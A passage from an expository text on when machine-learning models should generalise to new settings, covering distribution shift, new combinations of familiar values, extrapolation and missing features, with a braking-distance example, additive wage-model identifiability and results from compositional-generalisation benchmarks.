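# When a learned system should generalise to new settings: new combinations, extrapolation and missing features

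## What a claim of generalisation asserts

A machine learning model generalises when it succeeds on cases outside its training examples. Training fits the model to a set of examples, but the model is useful only if the fitted rule also holds for later cases. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) write in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that a model generalises well if its rules apply to the "new test situations we are interested in". A claim of generalisation is therefore incomplete unless it specifies those situations and how they relate to the training data.

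The new situations are often unlike the old ones. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) cites medical models that may fail under another hospital's imaging conditions and driving models that may fail in unfamiliar light, but also image models that still work on a new dataset, though less accurately. Since models can either fail or carry over, a forecast has to be based on how the new cases differ from the old.

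### A braking example

A car brakes with locked wheels on a level road. Friction has to absorb the kinetic energy ½mv² over the braking distance d. The friction force is μmg, so the mass m cancels and

d = v²/(2μg).

Here v is the speed in metres per second, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), and μ is the coefficient of friction, a number for how well the tyres grip the road. Take μ as 0.7 on dry road and 0.4 on wet. The training data hold three measurements:

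| Surface | Speed | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|
| dry | 10 m/s | 7.3 m |
| dry | 20 m/s | 29.1 m |
| wet | 10 m/s | 12.7 m |

The learner receives the speed, the word "dry" or "wet", and the distance, but not the formula or either value of μ. Someone claims that the trained model will also give the right distance for a wet road at 20 m/s, a dry road at 40 m/s, and a car with worn tyres, although nobody recorded the tread.

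A *factor of variation* is any property that differs between cases, whether or not it is recorded, such as speed, surface, tread or the colour of the car. Mucsányi and colleagues call it a cue and stress that it belongs to the data and is independent of the model. A *feature* is a quantity that the model receives or computes from a case. The *feature map* is the rule that turns the raw case into features. Here a person chose to record speed and surface and discard the rest, whereas in a neural network, training produces much of the feature map. The *target* is the property that the model should predict, in this case the braking distance.

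The *training distribution* determines which training examples can occur and how often. The *test distribution* does the same for the new cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, writes P for the first and Q for the second, and examines when a low average error under P implies a low one under Q. The *training support* is the set of combinations of feature values that the training distribution can produce. In the example it has three members. A wet road at 20 m/s is outside the support because "wet" and 20 m/s each occur in training, but never together.

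A case is *in-distribution* if it comes from the training distribution and *out-of-distribution* otherwise. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a translation system that learned from United Nations documents, for which new United Nations documents are in-distribution.

### Shifted inputs and changed relations

Formally, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) counts test data as out-of-distribution when the joint distribution of the features X and the target Y differs from the one in training. The joint distribution is a product, P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X), and either factor can change. P(X) is the frequency of each set of features, and P(Y | X) describes how the target relates to the features.

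If only P(X) changes, this is a *covariate shift*, or input shift. A rainy winter brings more wet roads, but a car travelling at 10 m/s on a wet road still stops in 12.7 m. If P(Y | X) changes, the old answers become wrong for the same features. For example, if a road crew lays a rougher surface whose friction when wet is 0.5, the features are still "wet, 10 m/s", but the car now stops in 10.2 m. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls this concept shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* calls it semantic shift, a name that *From Approximation to Emergence* reserves for changes in a hidden nuisance, instruction or mechanism. In label shift, the target's frequencies change but the distribution of features for each target value stays the same, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms do not change.

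Whether an event shifts the inputs or changes the relation depends on the feature map. If the record had contained the friction coefficient instead of the word "wet", the new road surface would have been an input shift, with an unfamiliar value of 0.5 under an unchanged formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the most common mistake as naming a shift without checking that the supposedly stable part is stable. An engineer who classifies the resurfaced road as covariate shift makes this mistake, because the relation between the recorded features and the output has changed.

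Wiles and colleagues make this assumption explicit. In their set-up, one fixed process produces images from attributes such as shape and colour, and only the frequencies of the attributes differ between training and test. Some input shifts are then easy to correct in principle. If wet roads make up a tenth of the training cases and half of the test cases, the learner can give each wet example more weight, in proportion to the ratio of test frequency to training frequency. *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) distinguishes such "reweighted" shifts, where training and test share a support, from shifts to cases outside the training support. A wet road at 20 m/s never appears in training, so there is no example to reweight, and any prediction requires further assumptions.

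*Learning to Extrapolate* calls every prediction outside the support extrapolation. This includes both the wet road at 20 m/s, which puts familiar values in a new combination, and the dry road at 40 m/s, where the speed itself is new. Under the narrower use, which requires at least one factor to lie beyond its observed range, only the second is extrapolation.

### Why "out-of-distribution" predicts little

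The label "out-of-distribution" can cover every difference between two distributions, so it gives little information about any particular one. *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not* (Farquhar and Gal, 2022) criticises the difference-in-distribution definition for this reason. It distinguishes four types of data under this label (transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions) and warns that researchers may mistake progress on a limited set of cases for progress on all. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an out-of-distribution test may involve a new starting state, a new way of observing, new dynamics, a new reward, or several of these together.

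In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) set up more than 700 out-of-distribution tasks. For each task, they removed one kind of material from the training data, such as every compound that contains magnesium, and tested the model on the removed materials. The main target was formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. They scored predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. On one large database, a graph neural network scored above 0.95 in 85% of the tasks that left out a single element, while boosted decision trees, a much simpler method, did so in 68%. Both did badly on a few nonmetals, with scores below zero for hydrogen and fluorine.

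All of these tasks carry the same label. To explain why their results differ, Li and colleagues looked at where the test materials lay in the model's feature space. With magnesium left out of training, 76% of the magnesium compounds fell in regions that the training data covered well. With oxygen left out, 87% of the oxygen compounds fell outside such regions. The model scored close to zero on those compounds and above 0.9 on the rest. More training data did not improve predictions for the uncovered cases. When the training set for the hydrogen task grew from ten thousand to a million structures, the error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold.

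The coverage measure is rough because it works on a two-dimensional projection of the features and does not track the error case by case. A separate analysis traced the failures on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen mainly to a different relation between chemistry and energy, so poor coverage and a changed relation may both contribute. The study's claim about the feature map is better supported. A model can place an unfamiliar element among familiar ones if it describes elements by their electronegativity and place in the periodic table, but not if it gives each element its own on-off feature, because the missing element's feature was off in every training example.

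The hardest cases are those that no learner can be sure of solving. Suppose that every circle in the training images is red and every square is blue. A rule based on shape and a rule based on colour then fit the training data equally well, but they disagree about a red square. Mucsányi and colleagues call a set-up like this underspecified, because the right answer depends on which property the user cares about, and the training images don't show which one that is. The red square and the magnesium compounds are both out-of-distribution, but that term does not distinguish a problem that cannot be solved reliably without further information from one that is mostly easy.

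### Whether success should be expected, and whether it happens

We can judge whether to expect a system to succeed in a new setting from its training data, its features and whatever assumptions we are prepared to defend. This is a separate question from whether a particular model does succeed, which requires a test run to answer.

The first question involves assumptions because data alone never determine the answer for an unseen case. On a dry road at 15 m/s, halfway between two training speeds, a straight line through the two dry measurements gives 18.2 m. A curve that grows with the square of the speed also passes through both measurements and gives 16.4 m, which is correct. Nothing in the table favours the curve. A learner's choice between the line and the curve depends on its *inductive bias*, the assumptions by which it prefers some rules to others that fit the data equally well.

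The choice widens for cases further from the data. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) argues that infinitely many processes could have produced the data in a given training window, to within any fixed tolerance, and still diverge without limit outside it. No score on data from inside the window can reliably distinguish them. A prediction outside the window therefore rests on what the paper calls a structural commitment, made up of the feature map, the way the model encodes the target, and the class of models under consideration. In the paper's controlled study, correct features were necessary but not sufficient. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) gives a case where the commitment is a bias towards simple solutions. The test questions chain two facts and never occur in training. A learner with this bias may still answer them, provided that combining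 single facts is simpler than memorising every chain.

The assumptions that warrant a prediction are about the world, whereas inductive bias is a property of the learner. An engineer may have excellent reasons to believe that braking distance grows with the square of the speed and still train a model that fits a straight line. Whether a prediction is warranted and whether the learner will make it are therefore separate questions, which gives four possible outcomes.

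A failure to generalise points to the learner only if the training data were enough to learn the task from. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) calls a training set fair if a simple reference learner, which is given the structure of the task and memorises each step, learns the task perfectly from it. This happens when the training set includes every operation in the task with each of its possible inputs. The paper's smallest example uses eight logical sentences built from "if … then", "not" and an operator that changes nothing. Four well-chosen sentences cover every input to each operator, which determines the truth values of the other four.

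They then built a much larger fair task, with 500,000 training examples, in which a model had to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Four standard architectures scored between 47% and 54%, where random guessing among three equally common answers would score 33%. The best model, whose structure mirrored the task, reached 90%. Doubling the size of the word representations did not help the standard models, and the researchers blamed the architecture, mainly because it compressed each sentence separately before comparing the two. These are small models from 2019, and their scores are no guide to current systems. The argument does not depend on the models' age, but it does depend on a reference learner that receives the correct answer at every intermediate step. When the researchers withheld those answers, all the models failed on the hardest version, but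 by the researchers' own standard this failure no longer counted against them.

A model's failure is weak evidence about the model when there was no good reason to expect success. Geiger and colleagues found that earlier tests of logical reasoning had left whole patterns of inference out of the training data, such as De Morgan's laws for "all" and "no", and that the remaining data did not determine them. It is often unclear whether a failure is of this kind. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) reports that no tested model coped with all of its new combinations, gaps within a range of values and values outside that range, and concludes that the models had not learned the underlying mechanisms. But it leaves to later work the question of what the data must contain for the task to be solvable, so the data may be partly responsible for the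 failures.

Success is the ordinary good result when it was warranted, but a correct answer does not show that the model reached it in the warranted way. Mucsányi and colleagues note that a classifier can recognise cars by the highway behind them, which works until a car appears somewhere else.

The remaining case is success that the data, features and assumptions did not warrant. One such success may be luck, but repeated success means that the system had information nobody accounted for, possibly through a leak from the test cases. Mucsányi and colleagues find such a leak in *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization*, a paper on recognising objects across photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The paper compares versions of its method by their accuracy on the held-out styles, and the average rose from 79.9% for the baseline to 82.9% for the chosen version. Some of that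 gain may be specific to those pictures.

A model can also succeed by using a proxy, a feature that happens to vary with the missing one. It might predict well for worn tyres because the record includes the car's mileage. The knowledge may also come from elsewhere, especially from pretraining, the training on a large general dataset that many models undergo before they learn a specific task. Mucsányi and colleagues observe that no one can be certain a supposedly new task was absent from a large language model's pretraining data. Such success may still be useful. A face recognition system that had already seen everyone in the world would work well without ever having to generalise to a stranger.

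### Three questions to ask of a new case

Each claim about the braking model raises a different question, and we can answer each one, or at least argue for an answer, before running the model.

- For a wet road at 20 m/s: if every factor takes a familiar value and only the combination is new, do the data and the assumptions settle how the factors act together?
- For a dry road at 40 m/s: if a factor lies beyond the range seen in training, what reason is there to think that the fitted rule still holds there?
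- For worn tyres with no record of tread: do the features fix the target, or at least its probability, in the new setting as well as in training?

A real case can require more than one kind of generalisation. For example, a car on worn tyres may be travelling at 40 m/s, which is beyond the training range, while the record omits its tread. Extrapolating well to the new speed would not make up for the missing tread data.

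## New combinations of familiar values: when they should work

In a *recombination*, every factor takes a value that occurs in training, but those values never occur together in training. A case is written z = (z₁, …, z_K), with one entry for each of K factors. S₁ is the set of values that factor 1 takes in training, S₂ is the set for factor 2, and so on. The grid S₁ × … × S_K contains every way of choosing one familiar value per factor. The training support covers some points of this grid, and every other point is a recombination. The braking data have two speeds and two surfaces, so their grid has four points. Training covers three of them, so the wet road at 20 m/s is the only recombination. A dry road at 15 m/s is off the grid because no training case has that speed.

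The grid depends on what counts as a factor. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed definition of combinatorial generalisation, and distinguishes new combinations of features from new combinations of objects. If all the cubes in training are red and all the spheres are green, a green cube is a new combination of features. If a familiar cube and a familiar sphere never appear together in a training picture, a scene with both is a new combination of objects. The definition above covers both cases as long as the number of objects stays fixed and each object's description counts as one factor.

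### Familiar parts are not enough

The learner has a measurement for a wet road and another for 20 m/s, but it needs a rule for combining them. If water adds a fixed number of metres, the 5.5 m it adds at 10 m/s (calculated from unrounded distances) also applies at 20 m/s, so the car should stop in 29.1 + 5.5 = 34.6 m. If water instead multiplies the distance by a fixed ratio, the ratio of 1.75 at 10 m/s also applies at 20 m/s, so the car should stop in 51.0 m. Both rules fit the three measurements exactly.

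The formula gives 51.0 m, so the multiplicative rule is correct. It works because d = v²/(2μg) is the product of v², which depends only on the speed, and 1/(2μg), which depends only on the surface. This assumes that the friction coefficient μ doesn't change with speed. If standing water lifted the tyres at 20 m/s and μ fell to 0.2, the car would need 101.9 m to stop, but all three training measurements would be the same.

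Two factors *interact* when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Speed and surface interact when distance is measured in metres, because water adds 5.5 m at the lower speed and 21.8 m at the higher. They don't interact on a logarithmic scale, where water adds log 1.75 at both speeds. A claim that two factors don't interact is therefore incomplete without the scale of the target.

For some functions, no change of scale removes the interaction between inputs. One example is exclusive-or, which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

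| | Second input 0 | Second input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **First input 0** | 0 | 1 |
| **First input 1** | 1 | unseen |

The missing answer is 0. Ordinary "or" fits all three visible cells but gives 1 for the missing one. An additive rule gives 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, which isn't a permitted answer. Rescaling the output doesn't help, because each input alone raises the output, so an additive rule on any order-preserving scale predicts a still higher output for both together. A learner that allows every function of two inputs can put either 0 or 1 in the last cell, and the other three cells don't favour either.

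### How much an assumed structure saves

Five factors with ten values each produce 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations. With no assumed structure, a learner has to find a separate answer for each one. An additive rule needs only 1 + 5 × 9 = 46 numbers. One is the answer for a reference combination. For each factor, nine more give the change in the answer when that factor moves from its reference value to each of its other values.

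Pairwise interactions add a correction for each pair of departures from the reference. Five factors form ten pairs, and each pair needs 9 × 9 = 81 corrections, which brings the total to 856. Adding interactions among more factors quickly brings the total closer to the number of possible combinations.

| Largest interaction allowed | Parameters added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| none (additive rule) | 46 | 46 |
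| two factors | 10 × 81 = 810 | 856 |
| three factors | 10 × 729 = 7,290 | 8,146 |
| four factors | 5 × 6,561 = 32,805 | 40,951 |
| five factors | 59,049 | 100,000 |

If measurements contain no noise, the reference case and the 45 cases that change one factor, 46 in total, are enough to determine the additive rule. Adding the 810 cases that change two factors is enough to determine the pairwise rule. These 856 cases cannot be used to check whether the pairwise assumption is true, because an effect that appears only when three factors differ from their reference values would not change the result in any of them.

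### Which pairs the data must contain

The number of observations is not enough, even for an additive rule. Economists use such a rule to split a wage into a part for the worker and a part for the firm. Suppose that the data contain five wages for three workers and three firms:

| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worker A** | 20 | 23 | ? |
| **Worker B** | ? | 26 | 30 |
| **Worker C** | ? | ? | 28 |

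Worker A's wages show that Firm 2 pays 3 more than Firm 1, and Worker B's wages show that Firm 3 pays 4 more than Firm 2. Worker C earns 2 less than Worker B at Firm 3. These differences are enough to work out every missing wage. For example, Worker C would earn 24 at Firm 2 and 21 at Firm 1.

The next table also has five wages, and again every worker and every firm appears in it:

| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
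|---|---|---|---|
| **Worker A** | 20 | 23 | ? |
| **Worker B** | 23 | 26 | ? |
| **Worker C** | ? | ? | 28 |

Here we can't tell how much of Worker C's wage at Firm 3 is due to the worker and how much to the firm. If we raise Worker C's part by 10 and lower Firm 3's part by 10, all five observed wages stay the same, but the predicted wage for Worker C at Firm 1 rises by 10 and the predicted wage for Worker A at Firm 3 falls by 10. The additive rule determines only the sum of these two wages, which is 48.

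The difference can be seen in a graph with a dot for every worker and every firm, and a line for every observed pair. The graph is connected if every dot can be reached from every other along the lines. Jochmans and Weidner (2016), in *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data*, show that when the graph is connected, the additive parts have a unique estimate once a convention fixes their overall level. A graph in several pieces needs a separate convention for each piece, so *Ridge Estimation of High Dimensional Two-Way Fixed Effect Regression* (2026) makes finding the pieces the first step. The training images of red circles and blue squares also form a graph in two pieces, so even a learner that assumes the effects of shape and colour add up cannot determine what to do with a red square.

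Connections can also be too weak to be useful when the data are noisy. Jochmans and Weidner examine a network of elementary-school teachers in North Carolina that has large parts joined by only a few links. In a simple model of test scores, the usual formulas understated the standard errors of the teachers' effects by about 40% on average.

Connected data can be enough to complete a table without providing any check on the rule. According to *Exact Inference in Fixed-Effect Regressions with Concentrated Identifying Variation* (2026), the comparisons that cancel every additive effect correspond exactly to cycles in the graph, apart from repeated observations of the same pair. The connected wage table has no cycle, so it would fit an additive rule whatever the five wages were. The disconnected table has one, formed by Workers A and B at Firms 1 and 2. There 20 + 26 = 23 + 23, as additivity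 requires, but this does not test the rule for Worker C. The braking data have three lines, four dots and no cycle, so the three distances cannot be used to determine whether to add metres or multiply by a ratio.

*Complementarities in Sparse Two-Sided Interaction Models* (Crippa, 2025) allows a limited interaction between the two sides of a pair. The expected outcome is α + ψ + βαψ, where α belongs to one side, ψ to the other, and β measures their interaction. Variation within a cycle of four observed pairs identifies β, and a connected graph of observed pairs then identifies the αs and ψs. Identifying richer interactions requires patterns of observed pairs that sparse data rarely contain. In Crippa's application to World Bank projects, β is negative, so more able managers add more value in less productive countries.

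This model contains a family of rules that all fit the three braking measurements. With β = 0 the rule is additive and predicts 34.6 m. With β = 0.1 it predicts 41.5 m, and as β grows the prediction approaches 51.0 m. Crippa points out that we can inspect the pattern of observed pairs but can only restrict the interaction by assumption.

Relations between entities raise the same problem. Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, studies models that give each entity a position and each relation a displacement, so that a + x = b when a stands in relation x to b. Suppose that in reality, following x and then y always leads to the same entity as following z. A model may learn facts about all three relations that still don't determine this law, if the z facts concern pairs of entities separate from those in the x and y facts. Under Rydel's criterion, the facts determine the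 law only if it holds in every arrangement of positions and displacements that fits them.

One extra fact can be enough to determine the answers to new combinations. If a model has been trained on a + x = b and b + y = c, then the new fact a + z = c implies that x + y = z. In Rydel's small linear networks, which were already familiar with each relation, adding such a fact raised accuracy on withheld z facts to between 77% and 100%, compared with 3% to 11% for networks that continued without it. The criterion assumes that steps combine by addition.

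### A theorem for a known rule of combination

Pictures have too many possible values for a table. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, prove a result for continuous factors and complex outputs. They assume that the true process has the form

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)).

Each component function φ_k turns one component's description into an intermediate result. In the main example, a description gives the position, shape, size and colour of a small figure, and the intermediate result is a picture of that figure alone. The composition function C combines these results, for instance by laying one picture over the other. The model uses the same C but learns its own component functions.

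The theorem places two conditions on the training data. The first, *compositional support*, requires each component to take the same set of values in training as in the test. The second, *sufficient support*, requires the training cases to show how each part of a component's intermediate result affects the output. For overlapping figures, each pixel of every version of the background figure must be visible in at least one training picture. The theorem also requires some smoothness and one starting point at which the model's components agree with the true ones.

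Under these conditions, a model that matches the true process everywhere in training also matches it on every test combination. The proof uses the chain rule from calculus. When one component's description changes slightly, the change in the output equals C's rate of change with respect to that component's intermediate result, multiplied by the change in that result. The change in the output is known from the training data, and the form of C is also known. With sufficient support, we can then solve for the component's own rate of change, if necessary by pooling several pictures in which different pixels are hidden. This gives a system of differential equations that has only one solution from the given starting point. Training therefore determines the components, and C can combine them in any new combination.

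The proof depends above all on knowing C. The form f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)) excludes nothing by itself, because any function fits it if C is the whole function and each φ_k passes its input through unchanged. In the braking example the true C multiplies. A model whose C adds can match every training measurement and still miss the wet road at 20 m/s by 16.4 m. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires the model and the world to share C. (With only two surfaces, the braking data also fall outside the theorem's continuous setting, but the reasoning is the same.)

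Rotation is a hard case for sufficient support. A strongly blurred square looks round, so turning it doesn't change the picture. If the training pictures include every level of blur but show the full range of angles only on strongly blurred squares, compositional support holds because each angle and each level of blur is familiar. Sufficient support fails because the data contain no information about how a sharp square looks when turned.

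The guarantee also requires that the learner receive the true description of every component and fit the training distribution perfectly. The theorem gives no bound on test error when a small training error remains. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Wiedemer and colleagues report a model that generalised although it broke the sufficient-support condition. They also expect that much less data would be enough if all components shared one function, as they would if the same figures could appear in either position.

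### Reaching a combination through smaller modules

Laying one picture over another is a simple rule, but a bird that picks up rice changes its posture and moves the grains, and nobody can write down a C for that in advance. *Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) replaces the known C with an assumed hierarchy of hidden variables. In its example, the words "peacock" and "rice" set high-level concepts, which set lower-level ones such as "beak", which in turn produce the image. A separate module produces each variable, taking only that variable's direct causes as inputs.

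They prove that a new combination is reachable if, for each module, some training combination already produced the whole range of inputs that the new combination requires. Different modules can rely on different training combinations. For example, a model that has never seen a peacock eating rice can learn how a beak and rice interact from pictures of chickens, and what the tail looks like from other pictures of peacocks.

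Sparse dependence helps because the fewer direct causes each variable has, the more likely it is that training has already covered the joint inputs in a new case. A module with two inputs of ten values each has 100 joint inputs to cover, while a module with five such inputs has 100,000.

The wet road at 20 m/s fails this test. The module that produces the braking distance takes speed and friction, and the training data never combine 20 m/s with wet-road friction. The theorem assumes nothing about how a module works inside, so it offers no guarantee here. If the data also included a measured stop of 51.0 m from 20 m/s on a gravel road with the same friction as the wet one, μ = 0.4, the distance module would have been trained on the inputs it needs. The learner could then carry the answer over without assuming that distance is a product. It would still have to discover that wet tarmac and gravel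 share a friction coefficient. Equal stopping distances at 10 m/s would suggest this but not prove it, because water might lift the tyres at the higher speed.

Kong and colleagues also prove that a learner can recover the hidden variables from images and text, under further conditions. The image must preserve all the information in the hidden variables, the distributions of these variables must vary enough with their causes, and variables on the same level must not directly influence one another. They list the last condition as a limitation and acknowledge that the hidden structure is hard to verify on real images.

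Modules can also be combined in a way that has no solution. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which studies reasoning in language models, considers several choices that all constrain one shared variable. Its condition is that training included a value compatible with all of these choices, which it calls a local witness. Suppose a bolt must fit both a bracket and a hinge. Training on bolts for brackets and bolts for hinges doesn't meet the condition unless it includes a bolt that fits both.

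### Interactions learned from simpler cases

In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) show how a model's outputs for small combinations of attributes can determine its outputs for larger ones. In their setting, m attributes, each on or off, set the distribution of a hidden concept, which generates the output. They assume that the logarithm of the concept's probability density is a sum of terms, one for each permitted group of active attributes, plus a normalising constant. Every subset of a permitted group must also be permitted. If two such models agree on the output for every permitted group, they agree for all 2^m combinations.

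For three attributes A, B and C with pairwise interactions only, the log-density L for the full combination follows from the smaller ones, up to the normalising constant:

L(ABC) = L(AB) + L(AC) + L(BC) − L(A) − L(B) − L(C) + L(none).

With twenty binary attributes, 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 observed combinations determine all 1,048,576. Roughly, the result also requires that the output preserve the differences between distributions of the concept, and that no attribute make a value of the concept impossible. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a switch that cuts a lamp's power, because that rules out every bright state.

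If A and B interact, the pair AB is on the theorem's list, so the training data must include it. Exclusive-or is a two-way interaction, so the theorem would require its missing cell to be in the training data. Yi and colleagues also confirm that if the model class doesn't restrict how attributes act, the observed combinations don't determine the unseen ones.

Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, require less of the training data, which vary only one factor at a time, as when a laboratory tests each drug alone. The test cases combine several factors. The model is a sum of separate effects and interaction terms of the form g(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + noise), where x₁ and x₂ are the doses, β₁ and β₂ are weights, and g is a curve. The noise is added before g is applied, so the spread of the outcomes gives information about the shape of g.

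Suppose the response is exp(x₁ + x₂ + ε), where ε is normal noise with standard deviation 1. With no drug, the median response is 1, and noise of one standard deviation either way gives values between 0.37 and 2.72. One unit of either drug raises the median to 2.72 and changes the range to between 1 and 7.39, so the median and the range grow by the same factor. Within this model class, that pattern indicates an exponential curve, which gives a median of 7.39 for one unit of each drug together. Adding the two separate effects on the median would give only 4.44.

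This result depends on where the noise enters the model. If the two effects simply added and the noise grew with the dose, the single-drug data could be the same. The proof also excludes polynomial curves and, when there are several interaction terms, requires the noise to enter them in distinct ways. A model with one such interaction term cannot represent two drugs that kill cells together but individually leave the whole distribution of responses unchanged, because its nonlinear curve would already show an effect for each drug alone. The extra structure does not consistently improve predictions on real drug data. On one collection of drug combinations, the method's mean squared error was 1.05, against 1.68 for an additive network, but on another the additive network did better, with 0.73 against 0.82.

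### A word whose meaning depends on its neighbour

Pairs of adjectives and nouns form a table much like the wage table. A small elephant is larger than a large mouse, so an additive rule in centimetres fails for "small", but a ratio to the animal's usual size works tolerably. "Fake" needs a different kind of rule, because a fake gun is not a gun. The meaning of "red herring" in an argument can't be worked out from its two words, since it is neither red nor a fish.

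A connected table doesn't help with the last of these. Seeing "red" with many nouns and "herring" with many adjectives connects the two words, so an additive rule predicts that "red herring" means a red fish. The data determine this prediction given the rule, but the prediction is wrong because the phrase's meaning isn't the sum of its parts.

Calling language compositional, meaning that wholes get their meaning from their parts, does not help either. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) cites Zadrozny's 1994 proof that this principle is formally empty unless one specifies the structure. For any language and any assignment of meanings, including the meanings of idioms, someone can construct a function that satisfies the principle. Wiedemer and colleagues name language as a case in which C is unknown and the learner would have to find it.

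The module condition separates the easier phrases from the harder ones. A learner that has never seen "red hair" can infer its meaning from "red fur" if it represents hair and fur by a shared property, such as the range of colours that natural pigment allows. It can't infer the figurative sense of "red herring" this way, because that sense belongs to the whole phrase, not to either word. The training data must contain the phrase itself, just as the result of Yi and colleagues requires the data to include every pair that interacts. Once the learner knows the phrase, it needs no example of "an obvious red herring", provided that the three words together have no further special meaning.

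## How trained networks do on new combinations

The clearest experiments on new combinations use images built from a few factors, such as shape, colour and position. Because the researchers know the factors behind every image, they can leave chosen combinations out of training while still including every individual value.

### A benchmark of seventeen methods

In 2021, Schott and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models on four datasets for *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*. dSprites contains simple flat shapes, Shapes3D shows a solid object in a coloured room, and MPI3D contains photographs of objects on a robot arm. For CelebGlow, an image-generating network altered faces step by step to vary the smile, hair colour and apparent age. Each model received an image and had to predict the value of each factor that varied, such as hair colour.

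The researchers split each dataset in four ways, each time using about 30% of the images for training. The random split is the baseline. The composition split tests recombination. In MPI3D, for example, two axes of the robot arm have forty positions each, and an image goes into training if at least one axis is in its first six positions. Every position of each axis therefore occurs in training, but 1,156 of the 1,600 pairs of positions do not. The interpolation split leaves out values inside the range, such as the middle one of three camera heights, and the extrapolation split leaves out values at the top of the range.

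The seventeen methods fall into three groups. Four first learned to describe images without labels for the factors, and a small network then learned to predict the factors from those descriptions. Ten learned directly from labelled images. The other three were large networks already trained on ImageNet, a big collection of ordinary photographs.

The score is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the factor's variance. It is shown in the table as a percentage, where 100 is perfect and 0 is what a model would get by always guessing the average. The first number in each cell is for a plain convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. The second is the best result among the seventeen methods.

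| Dataset | Random | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 82 / 96 | 33 / 68 | 83 / 86 | 58 / 67 |
| Shapes3D | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 99 | 49 / 68 |
| CelebGlow | 95 / 99 | 76 / 84 | 87 / 96 | 58 / 66 |
| MPI3D | 100 / 100 | 35 / 49 | 26 / 72 | 18 / 54 |

Networks did well on new combinations in Shapes3D but badly in MPI3D. Schott and colleagues suggest that this is because the floor, walls and object in Shapes3D stay in much the same places, so a network can get the floor's colour from one fixed spot. In MPI3D, it has to find the object first. The composition split makes this harder because it withholds most combinations of the arm's positions on its different axes. Even if the network has seen each axis position separately, a new combination can put the object somewhere the network has never seen it. The real photographs in MPI3D do not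 seem to explain the difficulty, since results were similar on a computer-rendered version.

To find out where the errors came from, the researchers also tested images in which exactly one factor had an unfamiliar value. This check covers only interpolation and extrapolation, because every factor in a recombination has a familiar value. The models predicted the other factors about as well as on the random split, though less consistently. In extrapolation, their predictions for the unfamiliar factor were closer to the training average than the true value was, so they would underestimate the size of a heart larger than any in training. Different architectures made much the same mistakes. On three of the datasets, their predictions for the unfamiliar factor correlated at 0.57 or higher with one another and at −0.48 or lower with the true values.

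### Giving each factor its own coordinate

Many researchers expected the problem to be solved by *disentangled* representations, which give each factor its own coordinate. A common way to learn one is with an autoencoder. Its encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, called latent values, and its decoder rebuilds the image from them. If one latent value records the shape and another the position, then an image of a square on the right can be a new combination even though each value is familiar. *The role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) describes the hope that such a representation would capture the compositional structure of the world, so that a model could recombine its parts.

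Their models generalised as hoped only in the easiest case, in which training omitted a single combination of all the factors. They failed when training omitted every image with a certain pair of values, such as all squares in the right half of the image, whatever their size or angle. The encoder alone could not have caused this failure, because Montero et al. got the same result when they skipped it and gave the decoder perfectly disentangled values.

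Other studies found that results depend a good deal on the dataset. In *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023), classifiers tried to recognise new combinations from the latent values of several hundred autoencoders. They performed essentially at chance on dSprites and MPI3D, while on Shapes3D some models reached nearly 30% after an adjustment for chance. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) is more positive, but it also used Shapes3D. Its encoders gave sensible latent values to combinations of object size and viewing angle absent from training, and its decoders could draw them.

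In the benchmark of Schott and colleagues, more disentangled representations were associated with better scores (a correlation of 0.63), but the disentanglement methods still did worse on the new splits than networks that learned directly from labels. If one study reports success on Shapes3D and another reports failure on MPI3D, their findings about disentanglement may therefore be consistent, and the results may differ only because of how hard the images are to separate into their underlying factors.

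### Failing to encode and failing to decode

An autoencoder can fail on a new combination in two ways. The encoder may assign it the wrong latent values, or the decoder may produce the wrong image from correct values. In *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), Montero, Bowers and colleagues tried to separate these errors. They needed strongly disentangled models, so they used a training task that rewards encoding each property in separate coordinates. The model receives two images and an instruction, and has to redraw the first image with one property, such as shape, taken from the second.

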